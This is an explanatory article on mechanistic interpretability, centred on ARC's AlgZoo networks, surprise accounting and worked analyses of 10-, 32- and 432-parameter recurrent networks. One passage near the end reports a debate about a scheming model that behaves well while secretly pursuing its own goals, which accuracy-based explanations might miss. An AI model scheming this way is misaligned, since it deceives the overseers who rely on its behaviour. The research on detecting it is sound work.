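# How much of a neural network can be understood, parameter by parameter, and why small networks remain hard

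## What it means to understand a network parameter by parameter

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. In a language model, the inputs stand for pieces of text and the outputs are scores for what might come next. The network's parameters, or weights, are further numbers that determine which function it is. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, but the people who ran the training usually cannot say how the finished network does it. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour through the computation that its weights carry out.

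The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend, released a collection of tiny trained networks in January 2026. *AlgZoo*, the post that introduces them, reports that the largest network ARC's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. Commercial language models have billions or trillions. The comparison needs care because "understand" has several meanings in this field, and the figure of 32 is based on one of the strictest.

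### A network with nine parameters

Suppose a network has to output the larger of two numbers, a and b. Three neurons are enough. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The function here is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so that ReLU(4) = 4 and ReLU(−2) = 0. These nine weights do the job:

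| Neuron | Weight on a | Weight on b | Weight from neuron to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The output is ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). For a = 3 and b = −1, the neurons take the values 4, 0 and 1, and the output is 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. For a = 3 and b = 5, they take the values 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. A neuron's value on a particular input is called its activation. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and larger networks stack layers, with each layer taking the previous layer's activations as its inputs. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU, stacked layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

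Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Here the loss is the squared difference between the output and the right answer. Suppose neuron 1's output weight is 0.5 when it should be 1. On a = 3, b = −1, the network gives 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 instead of 3, so the loss is 4. Calculus shows that the loss changes at a rate of −16 with respect to that weight, so raising the weight lowers the loss. Raising it by 0.16, one hundredth of the size of that rate, brings the weight to 0.66, the output to 1.64 and the loss to about 1.85. Real training adjusts all the weights at once and repeats the step many times. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how a language model starts with random weights and then goes through trillions of rounds of predicting the next word, with a small adjustment after each.

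Training would be unlikely to arrive at the tidy values in the table. If neuron 1's two input weights were 2 and −2 and its output weight 0.5, the network would compute exactly the same function. The function also stays the same if the input weights are multiplied by any other positive number and the output weight is divided by it. Infinitely many sets of nine numbers therefore give a perfect answer, and training tends to stop at a set that is only nearly perfect, so we can learn very little from a single weight by itself.

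A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. It keeps a list of activations, called its hidden state, and at each step computes a new hidden state from the old one and the next item. It uses the same weights at every step, so a few parameters can carry out a fairly long calculation. Most language models are transformers, which alternate layers of ordinary neurons with attention layers. An attention layer scores how relevant each earlier position in the text is to the current one, then mixes information from those positions in proportion to the scores.

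### Why reading the weights is not enough

Anyone who has the nine numbers can work out the output for any input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a trace of every step of such a calculation on one input the "straightforward explanation" of a network. The trace amounts to a formal proof that this input leads to that output, and one exists for every network, however large. But it is a bad explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), scores the trace against a list of explanatory virtues and finds that it is accurate and complete but treats every input separately and does not compress the original weights at all.

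Tracing the nine-parameter network on (3, −1) doesn't explain what it does with (3, 5). A better explanation covers every pair of numbers (a, b). The network computes ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), which equals b whatever its sign, and neuron 1 adds the amount by which a exceeds b, or nothing if a is smaller.

It is an open question whether large networks can be described compactly enough for people to understand them. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that researchers have a complete description of their image classifiers and Go programs, down to every weight and operation, but still do not feel that they understand how these systems work. They held that understanding has, at least so far, required a compact description. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without losing, but Go seems to need a very large and unknown number of rules,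 and any short list leaves out much that matters. They argued that much of what a capable network stores may also be impossible to summarize in a few rules, because the world is full of particular facts, such as that balloons are rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, which do not follow from any general principle. They left open whether people will one day understand such networks, only some future AI will, or nobody can.

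Researchers have begun to test the last of these. In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and collaborators at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had worked out from weights alone that a small network played the video game Pong. Their blog post is described in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra named the right game in all 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when they shuffled the weights. They then trained networks on three games of their own. In the network for a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found the nine holes every time, but it inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them, when the player actually has to choose a separate action to whack them. Across the three games, it recovered where things are on the board but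 mostly missed how the game works. A person can see much of the same layout in a simple heatmap of the first layer, because an input that is never active during training keeps its small starting weights.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar split with a different model. Ahmed gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all of the roughly 125,000 weights of small image classifiers as plain text, without tools. The model did local arithmetic well. For example, it correctly inferred that one network had gone through only about three training updates. It was much less reliable at identifying what the networks were for. It mistook a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy for one that sorts animal photographs. When Ahmed reordered the outputs of a network that recognises vehicles and animals, the model still found the division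 between the two groups at the new positions, but it misidentified every pair of classes it tried to interpret, apparently because it relied on the usual label order. Most of these results came from single runs.

Seeing the weights may also matter less than one would expect. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a study of networks that make clinical predictions, found that Astra could read only up to about a thousand weights unaided, and its results varied between repeats. With a calculator, it gave accurate answers about networks of up to 38,401 weights, and it did equally well when it saw only the networks' predictions.

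In one contrasting case, Goworek and colleagues had Astra write the weights of a network that plays Breakout, without any training. They then asked two AI models to translate the weights back into a program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, and each one carries out part of a plan made before the weights were written. A trained network of the same design has almost no zero weights and wasn't built from a written plan.

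### Parts of a network and how to test them

A whole trained network is usually too much to explain at once, so researchers study it in parts. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally. In the nine-parameter network, "how far a exceeds b" is a feature, and neuron 1 represents it. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. For example, neurons 2 and 3 together pass b through to the output.

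The usual test of such a claim is ablation, which means removing a part or replacing its activation with an average to see what changes. Setting neuron 1 to zero leaves a network that always outputs b. If a and b are independent draws from a standard bell curve, this network is right half the time, with an average squared error of 1. Replacing neuron 1's activation with its average, about 0.56, makes the output b + 0.56. This output is almost never exactly right, but the average squared error falls to about 0.68. How much a part appears to matter therefore depends on what the experimenter replaces it with. Ablation is harder to interpret in larger networks because, as Quanta Magazine reports, when researchers switch off one part of a language model, other parts sometimes change their behaviour and take over its function.

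Not every neuron corresponds to a feature as closely as neuron 1 does. A polysemantic neuron, for example, responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap.

### Three meanings of "understood per parameter"

In the most literal sense, a person understands a network parameter by parameter when every weight has a known role. The role need not belong to a weight in isolation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes to split the full list of weights into several lists of the same length, called parameter components, each of which carries out one mechanism. Read row by row, with the output weights last, the nine weights are (1, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 1, 1, −1). They are the sum of two components:

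- (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0), which adds the excess of a over b;
- (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, −1), which passes b through.

When b is the larger number, the component that adds the excess can be removed without changing the output. The method looks for components that reproduce the original network and are as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Even a perfect split would leave something unexplained. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) acknowledges, about a later method of this kind, that a short description of the weights in use on some input is only a proxy for a short description of the computation they perform.

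Another sense judges an explanation against the number of parameters, either by how long it takes to check or by how long it is. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) aims for explanations that prove a limit on the behaviour of a block of neurons, without trying all the inputs, in time proportional to the block's number of parameters. No complete check could be much faster, because reading the weights already takes that long. For length, ARC uses surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, how much an explanation assumes and how much it leaves unexplained. By this standard, a network is fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the weights, which cannot exceed the number of bits needed to write the weights down. This rules out brute force in all but the smallest cases. A person can go through the on/off combinations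 of three ReLU neurons, since there are at most eight, but a hundred neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰, and an explanation that listed them all would be vastly longer than the network.

The phrase can also refer to a comparison of size between the largest network anyone understands and the largest in use. A language model with 32 billion parameters is a billion times the size of a network with 32. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announces a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) reports that the company called it the largest model whose weights are open to the public. The model uses only some of its weights at a time, 104 billion according to NVIDIA.

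| Network | Parameters | Multiple of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest that ARC more or less fully understands | 32 | 1 |
| Largest in ARC's collection | 1,408 | 44 |
| Breakout network that Astra wrote | 20,486 | about 640 |
| Ahmed's image classifiers | about 125,000 | about 3,900 |
| A mid-sized language model | 32 billion | 1 billion |
| Kimi K3, weights in use at a time | 104 billion | 3.25 billion |
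| Kimi K3, all weights | 2.8 trillion | 87.5 billion |

These ratios compare size, which is at best a rough guide to difficulty. Two AI models turned the Breakout network back into a program within minutes, although it is 640 times as large as the network that marks ARC's limit. Yet ARC has put substantial effort into a trained network of 432 parameters, only 13.5 times the limit, and has not fully understood it.

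### Why progress is slow

ARC's post suggests two reasons why full understanding has not got beyond a few dozen parameters: the problem is hard, and too few people have tried to solve it. ARC's researchers call the next step for their 432-parameter network "a formidable research challenge", and Lillicrap and Kording's doubts about compact descriptions also suggest that the problem is hard. But ARC also thinks that the "ambitious" part of the field, which wants to understand networks completely, has put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex networks and has preferred to partly understand very complex ones. It suspects that this is partly due to confusion about what counts as an explanation. The two reasons are compatible but lead to different advice, because more people and money should soon produce results on networks of a few hundred parameters if the main obstacle is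 a lack of effort, but may not if it is the difficulty of the problem.

The cases below run roughly in order of size, from a recurrent network with 10 parameters to language models with more than 30 billion. In the smallest networks, researchers can check a claim of complete understanding against the whole network. In larger ones, they settle for other standards, such as a proof about accuracy, a prediction that matches experiment, or an ablation that has the expected effect.

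## Networks of 10 and 32 parameters that have been understood

AlgZoo, which ARC released in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC trained them on simple algorithmic tasks and groups them into four families by task. It has spent by far the most time on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. In the list (0.3, 2.1, −0.5, 1.4), the second-largest number is 1.4, so the right answer is the fourth position. Language models do such tasks easily, so ARC regards fully understanding these networks as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

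Every network in this family has a single layer of d neurons and reads a list of n numbers one at a time. Its hidden state h is a list of d activations that all start at zero. For each number x in the list, the network computes

new h = ReLU(R × old h + w × x)

and after the last number it computes

scores = O × h.

Here w contains d weights, one from the input to each neuron. R is a grid of d² weights that connect every neuron to every neuron, itself included. O has n rows of d weights. Each row produces the score for one position in the list, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. The number of parameters is d + d² + nd. A network with two neurons that takes lists of two numbers has 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 parameters, and one with four neurons that takes lists of three has 4 + 16 + 12 = 32. The network of 432 parameters that ARC has not managed to explain has 16 neurons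 and takes lists of ten.

ARC measures accuracy on lists of numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, then tries to use the weights to explain that accuracy.

### Ten parameters

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller. ARC's analysis of the trained network led to a tidier hand-built version that always gets the answer right. Its input weights w are 1 and −1. The rows of R are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the rows of O are (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

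On the list (2, 1), the first number gives the activations ReLU(2) = 2 and ReLU(−2) = 0. R turns (2, 0) into (−2, 2). The second number adds (1, −1), which makes (−1, 1), and ReLU changes this to (0, 1). The scores are 0 − 1 = −1 for the first position and 0 + 1 = +1 for the second, so the network picks the second position, which holds the smaller number.

The same thing happens with any list (x, y). If x is positive, the first neuron stores it, and if x is negative, the second neuron stores its size. In both cases R turns the stored value into (−x, x). After the second number, the neurons hold ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x − y). The two scores are y − x and x − y, so the smaller number always gets the higher score.

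The trained network's weights are less neat than those of the hand-built version. To make them easier to read, ARC first rescales each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. As in the nine-parameter network, this leaves the function unchanged. The rescaled network has input weights of exactly 1 and −1, and its other weights have the same signs as in the hand-built version. The rows of R are (−p, q) and (r, −s), where p and s are at most 1 and q and r are at least 1.

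Let D be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. The network is right if D is positive when x is larger than y and negative when y is larger than x. D equals B times the second neuron's final activation minus A times the first's, where A and B are positive sums of output weights. Because the neurons are ReLUs, D is an ordinary weighted sum of x and y for as long as the same neurons are switched on. Working through the equations gives six cases:

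| Sign of x | Range of y | Neurons on at the end | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | above rx | first | A(px − y) |
| Positive | between px and rx | both | (Ap + Br)x − (A + B)y |
| Positive | below px | second | B(rx − y) |
| Negative | above sx | first | A(qx − y) |
| Negative | between qx and sx | both | (Aq + Bs)x − (A + B)y |
| Negative | below qx | second | B(sx − y) |

When only one neuron is on, D always has the right sign. In the top row, for example, y > rx ≥ x, so y is the larger number and D should be negative. It is, because px ≤ x < y. Similar reasoning covers the other three rows with only one neuron on.

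All the network's mistakes therefore happen when both neurons are on. It would make no mistakes there either if the weight on x exactly equalled the weight on y, because D would then be a multiple of x − y. In the trained network the two weights agree to within about 1 part in 2,048, or 2¹¹. The network should switch its answer along the line y = x, but the slope of its actual line is off by about 1/2,048. Near 45 degrees, a change in slope tilts a line by about half as much in radians, so the network is wrong in a wedge of about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the origin. The two wedges together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian. Because x and y are drawn from a bell curve, the point (x, y) is equally likely to lie in any direction around the full circle of 2π radians. The error rate is therefore about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. ARC ran the network and measured a rate very close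 to this.

### Estimates that do not rely on samples

ARC calls this kind of figure a mechanistic estimate, meaning a prediction of a network's accuracy or average output deduced from its weights, without running the network on random inputs. For ARC, an explanation of a trained network amounts to a mechanistic estimate of its loss. In these examples, ARC estimates accuracy instead, which is closely related to the training loss.

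A mechanistic estimate can be very poor, such as a guess, made without looking at the weights, that a network choosing between ten positions will be right 10% of the time. ARC therefore grades its estimates. One test is whether an estimate matches sampling, meaning that its squared error is no larger than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is a, running it on N random lists gives an estimate with an average squared error of a(1 − a)/N. For a network with 98.5% accuracy, the typical error is about 1.2 percentage points with 100 lists and 0.12 with 10,000. The analysis of the 10-parameter network easily passes, because it takes a handful of operations to get a result that would require tens of thousands of samples.

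ARC's *Competing with sampling* conjectures that this is always possible. Under this conjecture, which ARC calls the matching sampling principle, every network design has an estimation procedure, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation the procedure can use, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the weights. Given the weights, the explanation and roughly the time needed for N runs of the network, the procedure should have a squared error no larger than that of averaging N random runs, which is the variance of the network's output divided by N.

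To see why this might be true, suppose a circuit takes 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. A simple calculation from its gates gives an estimated average output of 0.5, but the real average is 0.49. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference. ARC argues that a gap this large cannot be a fluke across 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, so something in the circuit's structure must produce it, and an explanation can describe that structure. For instance, different gates may reuse the same inputs. Or perhaps only the first 10 inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to include the fact that the other 90 inputs are irrelevant, and the procedure can check the 1,024 combinations. If it has time for just 512, it can check those and assume an even split for the rest, which is still slightly better than sampling.

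Stated this way, the conjecture has a loophole, because the "explanation" could be the correct answer written down. ARC closes it by splitting the input into a context and a remainder, and requiring estimates that are good on average over random contexts. For a network that reads lists, the context might be the first number. The procedure would then have to estimate the network's accuracy on lists that begin with 0.7, on lists that begin with −1.2, and so on, so one memorised figure would not be enough.

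The basic conjecture is only that a suitable explanation exists. ARC also has a version in which someone can find the explanation in about the time that training took, by following the training process. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), which tests the approach on random networks, includes a similar condition that the estimator must have access to the history of training, or to whatever other process selected the parameters.

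"Mechanistic" still has no precise definition. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by one of ARC's researchers, acknowledges this and offers a rule of thumb that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Its example is estimating how many of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers at random and finds that 520 do. A sampling estimate is then 52%. A mechanistic estimate starts by assuming that the split is even and that each number is independent of the others. The checks settle only those 1,000 cases, so the estimate moves from 50% to about 50.000002%. If the real share were 52%, this estimate would be badly wrong, but ARC would expect the excess to have an explanation. The rule still allows numbers to be chosen at random for checking, as long as the estimate does not treat them as representative.

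A commenter on *ARC progress update* objected that ARC had chosen a weak baseline. Averaging random runs is only the simplest sampling method, and others, such as importance sampling, draw more often from the inputs that matter most. ARC replied that its principle almost covers these methods too. One run of any sampling method can be treated as a network whose input is the method's random choices, and the principle then implies that a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate in the same time. The commenter still thought the emphasis was wrong, since the gain comes from using structure, whether or not the method also uses samples. This seems right about efficiency, but ARC bans generalising from samples for a separate reason, to avoid trusting a network because it behaved well on the inputs someone happened to try.

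### Counting surprise

Matching sampling is the easier of ARC's two standards. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, presented it in August as a practical intermediate target, and one that can be surprisingly difficult to reach. For full understanding, ARC uses surprise accounting, which it introduced in June 2024. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the formula:

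total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Both terms are in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. If an explanation gives an outcome a probability of p, the outcome still carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. The first term increases with each fact about the network that an explanation relies on, which prevents cheating by adding many convenient facts.

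ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true/false inputs. It has two halves that receive the same inputs, and a final gate that combines them. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. If TRUE and FALSE were equally likely each time, that would be 256 bits of surprise. An explanation can reduce the total by pointing out more and more of the circuit's structure:

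| What the explanation points out | Bits assumed | Bits unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so noticing that a gate is an OR lowers the surprise of each TRUE from 1 bit to about 0.415 bits. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates barely reduces the surprise by itself. But the patterns of NOT, AND and OR gates together show that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the final gate computes "A or not A", which is always true. ARC built the circuit by generating one half at random and then negating a copy of it, so there should be no further pattern to find.

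The method also gives an answer to an old puzzle about memorisation. If a network has stored unrelated facts, a table of those facts is a good enough explanation, as long as no other explanation has a lower total.

ARC's explanation of the 10-parameter network uses about 40 bits, or 4 bits per parameter. Rescaling takes no bits, because it works for any weights. Checking the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in R is larger or smaller than 1 in absolute value, takes 14 bits. Checking which of x and y has the larger weight in each of the four cases with one active neuron takes 4 more. In the two cases with both neurons on, the weights agree to 1 part in 2¹¹, which takes 11 bits per case, or 22 in total. The explanation leaves almost nothing unexplained, so there is little to add to these 40 bits.

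The count may even be slightly too high, because it repeats some information. In the one-neuron rows of the table of six cases, the weights on x and y differ by a factor of p, q, r or s, and ARC has already compared these four numbers with 1. Without the repetition, the total would be about 36 bits.

For full understanding, these 40 bits must not exceed the bits of optimisation that selected the network. If only about one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights did as well, for example, finding one would take about 40 bits. ARC does not measure the optimisation, but argues that 40 bits plausibly matches it, because training probably had to make the weights on x and y nearly equal to get so few errors. The storage size of the weights is a much looser limit, since ten weights at the common precision of 32 bits take up 320 bits.

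The totals also depend on which alternatives the person counting considers possible. Noticing an OR gate counts as one bit if the gate could only have been an AND or an OR, but as two bits if there were four equally likely kinds. Such choices are unlikely to change the conclusion in a case this small, but they could matter more when the total is close to the limit.

### Thirty-two parameters

The 32-parameter network takes three numbers as input, has four neurons, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC could have treated it like the smaller network and worked through every combination of active neurons. The first number can activate the neurons in only two patterns, depending on its sign. Each neuron has a threshold for the second number, and these four thresholds divide each case into at most five. The thresholds for the third number depend on the first two numbers, and they divide each of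 the resulting cases into at most 11. This gives at most 2 × 5 × 11 = 110 cases, compared with six for the 10-parameter network. ARC decided that listing them all would no longer be an adequate explanation.

The number of cases grows exponentially with list length, because each additional number multiplies it. For 16 neurons and lists of ten numbers, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 4 × 10³¹ cases. The real number may be far smaller, but an explanation that used even one bit for each of a million cases would be much longer than the 432 weights, which take up 13,824 bits at 32-bit precision. It could not count as understanding under surprise accounting. Working through it would also take far longer than running a reasonable number of random samples, so it would fail ARC's easier standard too.

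ARC shortened the work on the 32-parameter network by using approximate symmetries in its weights. A symmetry is a change that leaves the result the same, or alters it in a known way, so that one check can stand for several. For example, the task of finding the second-largest of three numbers has a symmetry, because the middle number stays in the middle if all three change sign. A network that respected this symmetry exactly would need only half as many checks. In a trained network, symmetries hold only roughly, so relying on them saves effort but introduces some error.

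The full analysis is in two sets of notes that ARC links to, *Symmetric RNNs* by George Robinson and *Heuristic explanations for 2nd argmax models* by Jacob Hilton. Hilton's notes contain two estimates of the accuracy, which take different amounts of computation because they use different symmetries. Because a single estimate might be close to the truth by luck, ARC adds random noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many altered networks. On this test, its method is roughly as efficient as sampling, whereas for the 10-parameter network it was far more efficient.

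ARC is less sure about surprise accounting. It thinks it "more-or-less" has a full understanding of the 32-parameter network, but says this is "less clear" than for the 10-parameter one. Counting the larger network as understood is therefore partly a matter of judgement. The largest network in this family that ARC claims without reservation to fully understand has 10 parameters.

As with the smaller network, the analysis allowed ARC to build a better version by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99% compared with the trained network's 98.5%. This is good evidence that ARC knows how a network of this type can solve the task, but it does not by itself explain why the trained network fails on 1.5% of lists.

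### Whether predicting accuracy amounts to explaining

ARC's analysis of the 10-parameter network gives an accuracy figure, but it also shows that the network goes wrong when the two numbers are nearly equal, why this happens and how to repair the weights. ARC's standards require only the figure, deduced from the weights with few enough assumptions or little enough computation. ARC does not expect people to understand the explanations of larger networks. It says that an explanation might be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible, and that an algorithm would use it to estimate the accuracy. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but says it may not be interpretability.

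One could reasonably object that an explanation nobody can follow provides no understanding, however good its predictions are. Lillicrap and Kording similarly hold that understanding needs a compact description. A rival standard is to translate a network into a program that people can read. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Bakalova, 2026) reports doing this for small transformers trained on algorithmic and formal-language tasks, of a kind that keeps working on inputs longer than those seen in training. The programs are written in D-RASP, a dialect of a programming language that simulates how transformers compute.

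An explanation can meet one of the two standards without meeting the other. For the 10-parameter network, "give the position of the smaller number" is a readable program that matches the network's output on all but about 1 in 13,000 lists. The corresponding program for the 32-parameter network, "give the position of the middle number", is just as readable, but it describes what the network should do and leaves out the 1.5% of lists where the network does something else. An accurate mechanistic estimate has to account for those failures, but it might do so through a long calculation over many cases that doesn't show a reader how the network finds the middle number on the other lists.

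ARC accepts this drawback because it wants to predict failures too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it directly would take about 10¹⁸ random samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million samples altogether, and multiply the results. This works even if no person finds the structure illuminating. But ARC's conjecture has to hold for large trained networks, and so far its best results on trained networks of this family are for 10 and 32 parameters.

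A separate worry is that an explanation of accuracy may leave out something important. Multiplying every weight in O by 10 would make the 10-parameter network's scores ten times as far apart without changing any answer, so an explanation of its accuracy can ignore the size of the scores, which is harmless here. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one participant raised the more serious case of a model that is scheming, or behaving well while secretly pursuing its own goals. The scheming may not affect performance, so an explanation of performance could leave it out. An explanation that tried to cover everything irrelevant to performance would consist mostly of things that do not matter, and the participant could not see how ARC would get it to include the scheming and leave out the rest. In 2026, someone who had returned to ARC replied that it now had much clearer answers to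 most of these questions than a year before, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

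## A network of 432 parameters that has not been understood

ARC's 432-parameter network has the same design as the two smaller ones, but it has 16 neurons and reads lists of ten numbers. Its parameters are 16 input weights, 256 weights between neurons and 160 output weights. Zihao Chen trained it and was the first to analyse it. ARC reports that it is 95.3% accurate.

The network has far too many combinations of active neurons to check one by one, so ARC's researchers looked for features, meaning quantities that particular neurons compute at every step. The 16 neurons are numbered 0 to 15, and the researchers found simple roles for five of them.

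### Five neurons that keep track of maxima

Neurons 2 and 4 form a nearly separate unit. They receive almost nothing from the other 14 neurons, and after rescaling, the weights that matter are all close to 1 or −1. If N2 and N4 are their activations and x is the number that the network is reading, then approximately

new N2 = ReLU(N2 + N4)

new N4 = ReLU(x − N2 − N4).

These two rules track the largest number so far. The proof uses the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. If a is larger than b, both sides equal a − b, and otherwise both are zero.

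Let M be the largest number read so far, or zero if they have all been negative. Suppose that N2 + N4 = M just before the network reads x. M is never negative, so ReLU doesn't change it, and the new N2 is M. The new N4 is ReLU(x − M), which equals max(x, M) − M by the identity. Their sum is max(x, M), which is the new value of M, so the sum is still right after the step. Both activations and M are zero before the first number, so the sum is right at every step.

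For a list that begins 1, 3, 2, −1, the rules give:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number up to the previous step, and neuron 4 holds how much the latest number has raised that maximum.

Three more neurons build on these two. Their rules, again approximate and with the old activations on the right, are

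new N7 = ReLU(N2 + N4 − x)

new N6 = ReLU(N2 − x)

new N1 = ReLU(N2 + N4 + N6 − N7 − x).

By the same identity, neuron 7 computes how far x falls short of the largest number so far. Neuron 6 does almost the same, but neuron 2 is one step behind and doesn't yet include the number just before x, so neuron 6 gives the largest number with that one left out, minus x. ARC calls this kind of feature a leave-one-out maximum.

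Neuron 1 holds M, the largest number when the one two places before x is left out. To see why, let p be the number just before x. N2 + N4 is the maximum and neuron 7 holds the maximum minus p, so N2 + N4 − N7 is p. Neuron 6 holds M − p, and adding p to this gives M.

In the example, after the network reads −1, neurons 7, 6 and 1 have the values 4, 4 and 3. Adding −1 to each gives 3, 3 and 2. The largest number is therefore 3. The maximum is still 3 without the third number but drops to 2 without the second, so the second number is the largest and the second-largest is 2. At the end of a full list of ten, neuron 2 leaves out the tenth number, neuron 6 the ninth and neuron 1 the eighth.

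Because the definition of M includes a zero, these neurons can't represent a negative maximum, but this makes little difference to the accuracy. The second-largest of ten numbers is negative only if at least nine of them are, which happens in 11 out of 1,024 lists, or about 1.1%. Even if the network got all of those lists wrong, they would make up less than a quarter of its errors.

### A better network built by hand

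Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. A network that computed all ten leave-one-out maxima, one for each position, would therefore have much of what it needs for the task. ARC built such a network by hand, with 22 neurons (726 parameters) and 99% accuracy.

As with the 32-parameter network, the hand-built version is more accurate than the trained one, but here it explains less about how the trained one works. The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't contain a copy of all 22 in the hand-built network. It must either do without some of the ten features or represent them differently. The hand-built network also can't account for the trained network's mistakes. It fails on 1% of lists and the trained network fails on 4.7%, so on at least 3.7% of lists, only the trained network fails.

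### Where the analysis stopped

ARC gives three reasons why it is hard to go much further. One is that the five neurons it explained are unusually simple. Each neuron has 17 incoming weights, one from the input and 16 from the neurons, so these five have 85 in total. ARC describes 15 of these as close to 1 or −1 and the other 70 as close to zero. Most of the remaining 11 neurons are more densely connected. A rule for one of them could have more than a dozen terms, all of different sizes, and there may be no identity that reduces it to something as simple as a maximum. Those 11 neurons have 187 incoming weights, and another 160 output weights turn the final activations into scores for positions.

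ARC has also not matched most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one, so the trained network may solve much of the problem differently.

Finally, ARC has not dealt with the errors in its own approximations. Suppose neuron 2's weight on itself were 0.98 instead of 1. If the largest number came first in the list and nothing later disturbed it, neuron 2 would hold only about 85% of that number by the end. The largest of ten numbers from a standard bell curve is 1.54 on average, so the error would typically be around 0.23, which is large compared with the average gap of 0.54 between the largest and second-largest numbers. Such errors matter more for neurons like neuron 1, whose rule relies on four others that are themselves approximations.

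ARC concludes that it has "some understanding" of the network but that its explanation is incomplete, because it hasn't led to an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. The work on the five neurons would count as a success by a looser standard, since it gives an exact, proven formula for what each neuron would do if its weights were tidy. Many studies of larger networks offer less. But the formulas don't explain why the network is right on 95.3% of lists rather than 80% or 99%.

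### ARC's public challenge

In the same post, ARC challenged other researchers to design a method for mechanistically estimating this network's accuracy that matches random sampling in mean squared error for the same amount of computation. This is the easier of ARC's two standards, but ARC would still regard a solution as "a major research breakthrough".

ARC proposes reusing its test from the 32-parameter network, which takes little compute, with enough noise in the weights to change the accuracy significantly. A better test, which takes more compute, is to average the squared error over networks trained from different random starting points. ARC has released five more networks with the same architecture, and a good method should work on those too.

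Sampling is hard to match on this network because the network is so small that one run takes only about 2,900 multiplications. A hundred runs take about 290,000 multiplications and give an estimate that is typically off by 2.1 percentage points, while 10,000 runs take about 29 million and reduce the error to 0.21 points. An ordinary computer does either in well under a second. A competing method has to get its answer from the weights with the same amount of computation.

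ARC expects that a solution would have to combine the search for features it carried out on the five neurons with the case-by-case checking, shortened by symmetries, that it used on the 32-parameter network. It also thinks an algorithm, rather than a person, would have to do most of this work.

### Attempts by outsiders

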